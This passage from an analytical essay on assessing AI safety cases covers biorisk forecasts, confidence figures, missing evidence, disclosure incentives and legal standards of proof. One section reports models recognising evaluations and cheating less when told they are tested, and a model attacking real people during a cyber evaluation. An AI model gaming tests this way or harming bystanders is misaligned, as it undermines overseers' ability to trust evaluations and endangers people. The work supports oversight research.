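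Researchers have also consulted larger groups about biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

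It would take a very long time to learn from experience which of these figures is right. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly favour one over the other, because the probability of that happening is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and about 86% if it is 1.5%.

Researchers can, however, check forecasts about intermediate steps. A group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result in advance. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on general questions, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had ranked specialists as the most valid source of estimates and worried that forecasters would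 lack technical knowledge. One trial is not enough to overturn that ranking, but it is a reason to test specialists' accuracy before relying on them.

After seeing the result and one another's forecasts, the participants gave estimates of biological risk that were much closer together. They also predicted that a future trial in which AI made people five times better at laboratory work would imply that the risk of an outbreak had doubled. A trial could check the forecasts of laboratory skill, but not the inference from skill to outbreak risk.

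### Ignorance behind a single number

Experts who give the same probability may know very different amounts. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". The gap between them is due to ignorance and would close if the person saw the other sides.

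Lohn proposes that experts on AI catastrophe report how much evidence they have for it, how much against it and how much they don't know. Two experts could both give a probability of 25% when one means 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, and the other means 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. This could explain part of the disagreement in one study of AI-caused extinction, in which a worried group's estimate was 250 times that of a sceptical group.

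The proposal makes missing evidence visible, but a regulator would still have to choose which figure to compare with the limit. The second expert's belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and the plausibility is 99.7%. Using belief would treat ignorance as safety, while using plausibility would lead the regulator to reject nearly every case in which much was unknown, as under an all-or-nothing standard. Lohn accepts ordinary probabilities for harms with plenty of data, such as common cyber intrusions, so the choice matters most for unprecedented harms.

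### Why practitioners distrust the numbers

People who write safety cases professionally mostly avoid these calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, from industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence as a number, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer.

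Some interviewees objected that nobody knows whether the methods work. One argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since managers trust numbers from engineers and may stop looking for other evidence. Another imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Several doubted that experts who understand a process well can express that understanding as a number, or that two experts would choose the same one. The methods also take a lot of work. One technique requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, and a real safety case can have about 500 elements.

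Most of these critics had never used the methods. Only two of the 19 interviewees had applied one to a real system, and one of those two was the person with a positive opinion, who found that experts could usefully correct a rough starting estimate. The interviewees were professional contacts of the researchers and may not be typical. The study is good evidence that the methods are hard to use and defend, but it did not measure whether they give wrong answers.

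The practitioners' own methods have similar weaknesses. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and one thought people trusted it too much. Nine complained that assessments were subjective, with or without numbers. Twelve had used defeaters, and one recalled that the first attempt uncovered about 25 problems that the organisation's earlier safety cases had missed. That is a good result for a method without numbers, but practitioners said they did not know when to stop looking for more defeaters.

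Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities against colleagues who would abandon them. They argue that anyone who prefers one set of safety practices to another must think it makes accidents less likely, which is a judgement about probability. They also criticise the aviation standard that preceded DO-178C because, as they see it, regulators demanded an extremely low failure rate, could not verify it, and accepted a list of good practices instead. They think it is useful for a calculation to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service, because the regulator can then decide openly whether to accept the risk.

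### What rough numbers can still do

Barrett and colleagues would use confidence figures mainly for comparisons, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and would have a developer start with doubts that are likely to be justified and easy to investigate. A ranking can stay the same despite large errors in the figures, but only if the figures are far enough apart. In the seven-day example, an error of ten points could reverse the order of detection (48%) and shutdown (56%), but would leave updating the safety case (81%) as the least urgent. The language models' answers about the eight defeaters give a developer little idea of where to begin, because seven of them lie within 11 points of one another.

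To approve a system, a reviewer has to know whether its risk is below the limit, which a ranking alone can't show. A rough estimate can be enough if it is far from the limit. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. If that is a yearly limit, the increase in risk that the median expert expected from more capable models, 1.2 percentage points, is 1,200 times the limit. Even if the experts overstated the increase a hundredfold, it would still exceed the limit. The comparison is loose, since the experts were considering language models in general and the limit would apply to one developer, but it shows that a poor estimate can be enough to justify refusing approval.

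A poor estimate can rarely justify approval under such a limit. If experts put the risk at 1 in a million but could be wrong by a factor of 100, the true figure might be 1 in 10,000. For rare catastrophes, a reviewer who uses a graded standard and is honest about the uncertainty will often reach the same decision as a strict reviewer. Grading makes more difference for frequent, limited harms, where evaluators can collect enough data to check their estimates, and for deciding what evidence to collect next.

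### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether reviewers' confidence figures are reliable by recording them for claims that will soon be settled. A reviewer might give a probability that an outside team will defeat a safeguard within a month, that staff will complete an unannounced shutdown drill in time, or that a trial will find no benefit to novices. The researchers could then compare the forecasts with the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the laboratory trial. Reviewers who don't put numbers on their judgements could take part by predicting yes or no.

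*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment on ordinary software to test whether engineers' confidence that a program has no faults leads to correct predictions of how long it will run without failing.

A useful record of reviewers' accuracy would have to be long. If reviewers give each of 1,000 claims a 99.3% probability of being true, about seven should prove false. If 20 do, the probability should have been only 98%, and an argument that needs seven independent claims of that quality would have about an 87% chance of holding instead of 95%. A few dozen results would not reveal the difference. The researchers would also have to record which claims failed together, because confidence in the whole argument depends on that too.

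Poor results on such claims would be a strong reason not to trust the same reviewers' figures for catastrophes. Good results would be weaker evidence in their favour, because someone who can predict the outcome of a drill may be unable to predict an attack that nobody has tried.

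## What the absence of evidence shows

Reviewers who use probabilities still disagree about how a missing test should affect their estimates. Some leave their estimate unchanged because they think they have learned nothing. Others treat the missing test as a warning, because developers have a motive to avoid tests that their systems would fail. Which view is right depends on why the evidence is missing. Reviewers can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information, to calculate how much the reason matters.

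Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer gives a system a 5% chance of being dangerous and then finds that an expected test result is missing. Let D be the share of dangerous systems for which developers lack this result, and S the share of safe ones. The chance that the system is dangerous is now

(0.05 × D) / (0.05 × D + 0.95 × S)

If D and S are equal, the answer is still 5%. If developers lack the result for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, it is

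0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) ≈ 17%

A missing test result can be reassuring, because developers may skip a test when a system is obviously too weak to do the harm in question. If the result is missing for 60% of safe systems and only 20% of dangerous ones, its absence lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 5% to 1.7%.

A reviewer who counts a missing result against a system must also count the presence of a result in its favour. In the 17% example, learning that the developer has a result to show lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 1.3%, before the reviewer has read it. Weighted by how often each case happens, 17% and 1.3% average to the original 5%. A reviewer who expected to become more worried whether or not there was a result should have started with a higher figure.

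A neutral gap in the evidence can still block approval. Nobody knows how to test for novel cyberattacks, so every developer lacks that evidence, and its absence does not distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. The reviewer's estimate therefore stays at 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% limit in the earlier release example. A strict regulator only needs to argue that nothing has lowered this estimate, not that the gap is suspicious. An inconclusive test is more likely to be a bad sign than a missing one, because a model far below a dangerous level of skill will usually fail clearly, while one near that level will often produce ambiguous results.

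### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should distrust a seller who stays silent about quality. Their argument also applies to developers and reviewers. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and anyone can publish a verified score for free. If reviewers assumed that silent developers had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only developers with a score of zero have no reason to publish, so reviewers can take silence to mean a score of zero.

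The economist Suijs summarises the result as full disclosure when disclosure is truthful and costless. Reviewers must also know that the developer has a score. These conditions often do not hold for AI.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of ten points. Developers below 20 then stay silent. A developer at 20 would end up with 10 either way, because paying for the proof takes away ten points and reviewers credit silent developers with their average score, which is 10. If proof costs 50 points, nobody publishes, and reviewers learn nothing from a developer's silence. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious when a cheap automated test is missing than when a trial with human novices is.

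Some developers may be silent because they have no result. Suppose publishing is free again, but a quarter of developers never ran the test and reviewers cannot tell which ones. Developers who score below 33 can then stay silent and be mistaken for developers without a score. Half of the silent group have no result and would average 50 if tested, while the other half average about 17, so reviewers should credit a silent developer with 33. If developers had to register each test before running it, reviewers could tell the two groups apart. A developer who expected a bad result could still decline to run the test, so reviewers would also need to know whether careful developers normally run it.

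Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed result might reveal a training method to competitors, or show which steps in making a pathogen a model got right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, was published with redactions. But these reasons apply much less to showing a result in confidence to a regulator with security clearance. If a developer refuses to do even that, the regulator has better grounds for suspicion. Courts sometimes draw a similar inference when a party withholds evidence.

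A developer may also stay silent because it cannot predict how people will react. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) analyses this situation. A high hacking score, for example, might attract security firms but alarm regulators. Silence can come from the best performers as well as the worst. Bond and Zeng cite a finding that restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings do not display them, while those just below do so to stand out from worse ones.

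People may not be suspicious enough when evidence is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of their counterparts trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI safety cases seldom get that feedback, since they may never learn what a silent developer knew.

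### No evidence and evenly balanced evidence

A reviewer might give a claim a 50% chance of being true because they know nothing about it, or because they have much evidence that points both ways. John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He used the "weight" of evidence to mean the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. (Bloomfield and Rushby use the word differently, for how strongly evidence favours a claim.) New evidence can add weight in Keynes's sense without changing the probability.

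Subjective logic, a relative of the Dempster–Shafer methods in the NASA study, records both quantities. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply it to safety arguments in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

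uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. To get an ordinary probability, an analyst usually adds half of the uncertainty to the belief. With no evidence, the figures are (0, 0, 1). With 49 pieces of evidence on each side, they are (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Both give a probability of 50%, but eight new favourable results would raise the first to 90% and the second only to about 54%. A reviewer deciding whether to wait for a missing trial needs to know which situation they are in, and can't learn that from the probability alone.

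Herd and colleagues work through a small argument whose top-level claim needs two subclaims. The first is that engineers have dealt with a particular hazard. It has two independent lines of support, one of which has no evidence at all. Either of two safety measures is enough to support the second subclaim. Given evidence of mixed strength, their method produces these figures:

| Part of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
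|---|---|---|---|
| First line of support for subclaim 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second line of support, without evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subclaim 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Subclaim 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Top-level claim | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

If all the evidence is missing, the top-level claim gets (0, 0, 1), which means complete ignorance, not that the system is unsafe. If reviewers fully trust all the evidence supplied, the claim gets (0.86, 0, 0.14). Some uncertainty remains because Herd and colleagues allow for a little doubt about each inference.

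In this example, the empty line of support does not weaken the developer's case, because the rule for combining independent evidence leaves the other line's figures unchanged. Treating the gap as neutral is reasonable if nobody could have collected the evidence, but not if the developer probably avoided a test. A reviewer who suspects avoidance has to enter some disbelief manually.

The method also has trouble when essential evidence is missing. Suppose the evidence for the first line of support is missing too, so nobody has any evidence about the hazard. The same rules still give the top-level claim a belief of about 0.27, because the multiplication rule assumes a starting chance of 50% for an untested subclaim and turns part of that into belief. Uncertainty rises to about 0.68, so a reviewer who reads all three figures would notice the problem, but one who reads only the belief figure would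 see some support for the claim even though there is no evidence about the hazard.

Lohn proposes reports on AI catastrophe with the same three parts and also shows how to discount an unreliable source. Suppose an expert reports [0.2, 0.8, 0], meaning 20% certainty of catastrophe, 80% certainty of no catastrophe, and no ignorance. If an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable, the report becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The analyst's doubt increases the ignorance figure and does not count as evidence for either outcome. A reviewer could discount a developer's assessment of its own model in the same way, but this may be too generous because a developer's mistakes probably tend to favour release.

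### When a passed test shows little

A test result in a safety case can be hardly more informative than no result at all. The value of a pass depends on how much more often safe models pass the test than dangerous ones. The table uses invented pass rates and again starts from a 5% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Can dangerous models recognise the test? | Safe models pass | Dangerous models pass | Ratio | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
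|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.6% | 49% |
| Yes, and they often behave well because of it | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 4.2% | 17% |

In the second row, the pass only lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 4.2%. Under an all-or-nothing rule that requires only a pass, the standard would be met, although the reviewer knows little more than before. More tests of the same kind may not help much. Ten independent passes would have a combined ratio of about 5.6, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others, so the real ratio could be much closer to 1.2.

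A fail is still informative in the second row, because it more than triples the chance of danger. An incident at the AI Security Institute supports taking failures seriously. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

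### How often models suspect a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". The highest recent figure comes from the AI Security Institute's work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. The model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true, and the figure is for one model in one test.

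Other tests give much lower rates. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, looked at hazardous tasks in which researchers could read the model's reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of episodes with a single response, and in 6% of episodes where it acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such counts can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

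Researchers can also ask models directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

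None of these figures gives the ratio that a reviewer needs. A model could suspect a test every time and still behave as it would otherwise, and a pass would then keep its full value. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. For a safety case, the important kind is awareness that changes behaviour, and the evidence about that is mixed.

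In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line announcing that the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The announcement cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. If runs are independent, an evaluator who tried the task ten times would see no cheating from Fable 5.2 about 2% of the time without the announcement and about 48% of the time with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the result tentative.

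In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously hazardous task could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning described the task as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but the model carried out the instruction.

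In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied behaved worse in safety evaluations than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but explaining what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and misinforming it about the purpose made them worse. Safe models may therefore fail because they misread the test. If this cut their pass rate from 95% to 70% while dangerous models still passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise a 5% probability that a model is dangerous to 5.7%.

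Developers and evaluators acknowledge that models' awareness of being tested may affect results, but they have not yet measured this effect well. The AI Security Institute got good results when it tested whether models undermine safety research, but wrote that it could not rule out an effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

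Developers could estimate the missing pass rate by training models to misbehave and counting how many pass. If 80 out of 100 did, reviewers would know to give a pass little credit. The accuracy of the estimate would still depend on how closely these models resembled one that had become dangerous by accident.

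## What courts do when proof is incomplete

Courts have always had to decide cases on incomplete evidence, and they apply an all-or-nothing rule at one stage and a graded one at the next. Both rules concern the elements of a claim, the facts a party must establish to win. For example, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must establish that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and injured the patient by doing so.

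In American courts, a patient suing over an injury first has a burden of production, which means offering enough evidence on each element of the claim for a reasonable jury to accept it. If the patient has excellent evidence of carelessness but none that it caused the injury, the judge can end the case before a jury weighs the evidence. If the claim survives, the patient then has a burden of persuasion. Jurors can believe the patient's account to any degree, but they must find for one side or the other.

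The burden of production is looser than aviation's DO-178C standard, because a judge requires adequate evidence on each element but doesn't prescribe the kind. A patient without an X-ray can call a nurse as a witness. If a regulator treated the subclaims of the cyber case as elements, a developer that had skipped the trials with human novices might still meet the burden with its hacking tests. A developer with no evidence about novel attacks would fail immediately, however good its other evidence.

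### How sure a court must be

Courts require stronger proof in some types of case than in others. Judges rarely put numbers on these standards, and many legal scholars object to doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) reports the figures below, which are typical of those used by people who do assign numbers. The last column follows from these figures.

| Standard | Typical use | Probability required | How much worse a wrong finding against the defendant must be than a wrong finding in their favour |
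|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Over 50% | Equally bad |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil cases, such as committing someone to a hospital against their will | About 75–80% | 3 to 4 times |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | About 95% | 19 times |

The same evidence can meet one standard and not another. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and a civil jury later held him liable for the same killings.

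The last column comes from comparing the expected costs of the two mistakes, as in the earlier formula for releasing a model. If G is the probability of guilt, convicting has the lower expected cost when

G / (1 − G) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one

If wrongly finding against a defendant is nine times as bad as wrongly finding in their favour, the threshold for finding against them is 90%. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends a similar view, that judges should minimise the expected harm to justice.

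How many guilty people a court acquits and how many innocent people it convicts depend on the strength of the evidence in its cases as well as on its threshold for conviction. If 1,000 defendants each had an 85% probability of guilt, a court with a 90% threshold would convict none of them and acquit about 850 guilty people. If each had a 95% probability, it would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people. A 50% threshold provably gives the fewest expected mistakes overall if the probabilities are accurate.

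Anyone applying these standards to AI needs to consider who has the burden of proof. A high standard protects the defendant in a criminal trial because the prosecutor has to meet it, but it protects the public in a safety case because the developer does. If a regulator instead had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous, it would have to allow a model with an 85% chance of being dangerous.

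Even when the developer bears the burden of proof, the legal thresholds are too low for catastrophic risks. A developer that proved safety by a preponderance of the evidence could leave an almost 50% chance that the system is dangerous. Proving safety to a 95% probability would leave a 5% chance, far above the 0.1% limit in the earlier release example.

### All of the damages or a share

A civil court could make the outcome graded too, by awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the claim is true. Whether this reduces error depends on how one measures error. For example, a claim for 100 might have a 60% probability of being justified. The right payment is 100 if the claim is justified and zero if it is not.

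| Award | Error if justified (60%) | Error if unjustified (40%) | Expected error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 48 | 2,400 |

Paying in full has the smaller expected error. But squaring the errors makes one error of 100 count as much as four errors of 50, and the proportional award then does better. The comparison goes back to *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard* (Kaye, 1982) and *Framework for Evaluating the Preponderance-Of-The-Evidence Standard* (Orloff and Stedinger, 1983). Kaye concluded that the ordinary 50% rule is right for most cases with a single possible defendant. Choosing a measure requires judging how much harm the errors do. An insurance company may not care whether it loses 100 once or 50 twice, but a large wrong award could bankrupt a family.

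*All-or-Nothing, or Something* (Pelled, 2021) extends the comparison to facts with many possible values, such as the size of a loss. The 50% rule then corresponds to awarding the median and the proportional rule to awarding the mean. The difference matters most when a very large loss is possible but unlikely. With a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000, the median is zero and the mean is 100. A regulator of catastrophic risk can't use the median, because nearly all the expected harm comes from outcomes that will probably not happen.

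Courts already make proportional awards in some medical cases. Suppose a patient had a 60% chance of dying, a doctor's negligence raised it to 100%, and the patient died. There is a 40% chance that the negligence made the difference, so the family gets nothing under the 50% rule. The families of all other patients in the same position would also get nothing, and the doctor would never pay for the mistake. Under the doctrine of "loss of chance", the family gets 40% of the damages, or $400,000 if the court values the death at $1 million. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) takes this example loosely from a Massachusetts case and counts 24 American states that use some version of the doctrine.

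Pressman wants courts to extend proportional awards to all injury claims, and two product lawsuits show why. In one, an intrauterine device raised the risk of a pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. On those figures, the device caused between 23% and 47% of the cases of the disease among its users, but the woman who sued got nothing. In the other, a swine flu vaccine raised the risk of a nerve disorder to about 3.4 times normal. It therefore caused about 71% of the cases among people who had the vaccine, and the man who sued recovered in full. If courts decided every user's claim the same way, the device manufacturer would pay for none of the harm it caused, and the defendant in the vaccine case would pay for more than it caused. Proportional awards would correct both totals, although nearly every individual award would be too high or too low.

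The 50% rule does even worse when many companies could be responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same drug, and the claimant could not show whose product had harmed her. If five companies each had a fifth of the market, none would reach 50% in any lawsuit, so none would be liable. The California court divided the liability by market share. Kaye thought that courts should ordinarily make the most likely defendant pay everything, even if the probability that it was responsible is below 50%, but he sometimes accepted proportional payment. One reason to prefer proportional payment when the same injury recurs is that the largest company would otherwise pay every time.

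Pelled argues that the better rule depends on who lacks the facts:

- If neither the parties nor the court can know them, proportional awards give people better incentives.
- If one party knows and cannot reliably show the others, either rule may be better.
- If both parties know and only the court doesn't, the 50% rule is better because it rewards the more convincing story, which is usually the true one.

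Gaps in AI safety cases fall mostly under the first two headings. Nobody knows how to test for novel attacks, which is a gap of the first kind. The second kind arises because a developer may know a good deal about its own model that a regulator doesn't. Pelled's analysis therefore gives some support for a graded response to the first kind of gap, but much less for a graded response to the second. However, the analysis concerns incentives in private disputes, and Pelled thinks fairness between the parties favours the 50% rule in most of them.

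A regulator cannot grant approval in proportion to the evidence, but it can come close by restricting a release, which suits a risk that grows with the number of users. Some legal theorists would give criminal courts intermediate outcomes as well. *Justice In-Between* (Picinali, 2019) compares the usual two-verdict system with one that has at least two standards of proof and a separate verdict for each.

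### The gatecrashers

If proof were only a matter of probability, courts would have to accept some verdicts that almost everyone finds wrong. In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work on probability also lies behind the method of counting defeaters, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them have paid. There were no tickets and nobody remembers who paid. The probability that a given spectator did not pay is 50.1%, which is over the civil threshold. The organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, and 499 of the verdicts would be wrong.

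Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. In another version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and one takes no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict him on that basis.

One reply is that people are prejudiced against statistics. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and a court that trusts a witness who is right 70% of the time should not ignore a 99% statistic. Most writers on the subject have instead tried to explain what statistical evidence lacks.

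Legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a probability is not enough if the evidence behind it is too thin. The evidence should be reasonably complete, including what a conscientious investigation would have found. This requirement puts Keynes's idea of weight into practice. It works well when a claimant who was hit by a bus sues the company that owns 80% of the buses in town, because the claimant could have looked for timetables or drivers' records. It works less well for the rodeo example, which rules out any further evidence, so nobody is at fault for the thin evidence.

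The philosopher Martin Smith explains the problem differently, using what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support when we would need an explanation if the claim turned out to be false. If a witness reports seeing someone climb the fence but that person had paid, we need an explanation, which must be that the witness lied or mistook one person for another. If one of the 1,000 spectators turns out to have paid, we don't need an explanation, because 499 of them did. On this view, no statistic of this kind is enough for a verdict, however high the number.

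Smith's account fits the rodeo case better than Nance's does, but Smith also treats a DNA match as no better than the rodeo statistic when police found the suspect only by searching a database. Yet some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested on such matches alone. In one Missouri case, the judge cited odds of one in a quintillion that somebody else had left the DNA.

Both ideas are useful to a reviewer of safety cases. A company might submit no tests of a new model and argue that nearly all earlier models did no serious harm. Nance would object that the company could have run tests and didn't. Smith would object that one harmful model among many harmless ones needs no special explanation. By contrast, a dangerous model would get a low score on a hacking test only if something had gone wrong, such as poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. A reviewer who looks for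 those explanations is looking for defeaters.

But regulators would be wrong to adopt Smith's condition. A court that finds a spectator liable blames that person, and it seems unfair to blame someone for belonging to a group. A regulator can delay a model because 5% of similar models proved dangerous without accusing anyone, so statistics that are too impersonal to justify a verdict can still be a good reason for caution.

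### Two elements at 60%

Cohen also noticed a difficulty with claims that have several elements. If a patient proves carelessness with 60% probability and causation with 60%, each element passes the civil standard. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The patient would win a case that is more likely to be false than true. Dependence between the elements can raise or lower the chance that both are true, which could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The same problem arose in Assurance 2.0, where 20 subclaims could each pass at 95% and still leave the conclusion improbable.

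Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, replaces the 50% threshold with a comparison between rival accounts. In the example, there are four possible accounts:

| Account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Careless, and caused the injury | 36% |
| Careless, but did not cause it | 24% |
| Not careless, but caused it | 24% |
| Neither | 16% |

The patient's account is more probable than any one of the three rival accounts, so the patient wins. Critics answer that the defendant doesn't have to choose one of those rivals, which together have a probability of 64%. Other scholars would have the jury judge the whole story at once instead of element by element. This removes the inconsistency but gives up the principle that proving each element proves the claim.

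*Common Sense on Standards of Proof* denies that there is a paradox and proposes an alternative to traditional probability. In fuzzy logic, one well-known alternative, a combined claim is as strong as its weakest part, so two elements at 0.6 give 0.6. Courts may reason this way, and it is defensible if the numbers measure how well a party has supported each element rather than how often such claims are true.

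Of these solutions, only judging the whole story is safe to copy in a safety case. If a model is safe only when two independent conditions hold, and each has a 60% chance of holding, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails and the model is unsafe. This is true even though "both hold" is the most probable of the four possibilities. A reviewer therefore has to estimate the probability of the whole conclusion.

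### Evidence that one side controls

Sometimes evidence is missing because a party destroyed it or won't produce it. Lawyers call the wrongful loss or destruction of evidence spoliation. A court can respond with an adverse inference, in which the judge or jury assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who controlled it.

In American federal courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. A federal appeals court allowed such an instruction for negligent losses too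 in 2002, but the drafters of the present rule rejected that approach for electronic records in 2015.

The distinction fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem. People who destroy records on purpose usually expect the records to hurt them, so intentional destruction is evidence about what the records contained. Careless loss mostly isn't, because careless people lose good and bad records alike. Judges also use the inference to discourage destruction, so its severity doesn't have to match the strength of the evidence.

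A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer has less need than a court to draw an adverse inference from missing evidence. In court, a defendant may gain by losing a crucial record, because the claimant may then be unable to prove the claim. A developer who loses the only evidence for an essential subclaim can't prove it, whatever the reason for the loss. The inference still matters if the remaining evidence would otherwise be enough. For example, a regulator who learns that a developer deleted the logs of a failed safeguard test should doubt the successful tests as well.

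### Lawsuits about AI

People who sue over AI systems often need evidence that the defendant holds to prove their case. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied disputes about AI and older automated systems and found that access to evidence frequently determined whether a claim could proceed. When courts ordered disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the cases often settled.

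The "privatization of proof" in the title refers to a circular problem. A claimant asks for access to a system, and the company replies that the claimant has not shown why access is necessary. The claimant can't show this without information that only the company has. Cen and colleagues list ten recurring arguments in these disputes. Companies argue, for example, that a general description of the method is enough, that a human made the final decision, or that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The claimant may also lack the expertise, computing power and software tools to examine what the company hands over.

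The clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA from crime scenes. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court thought that published articles and validation studies were enough for the defendant to assess the program. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, observing that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

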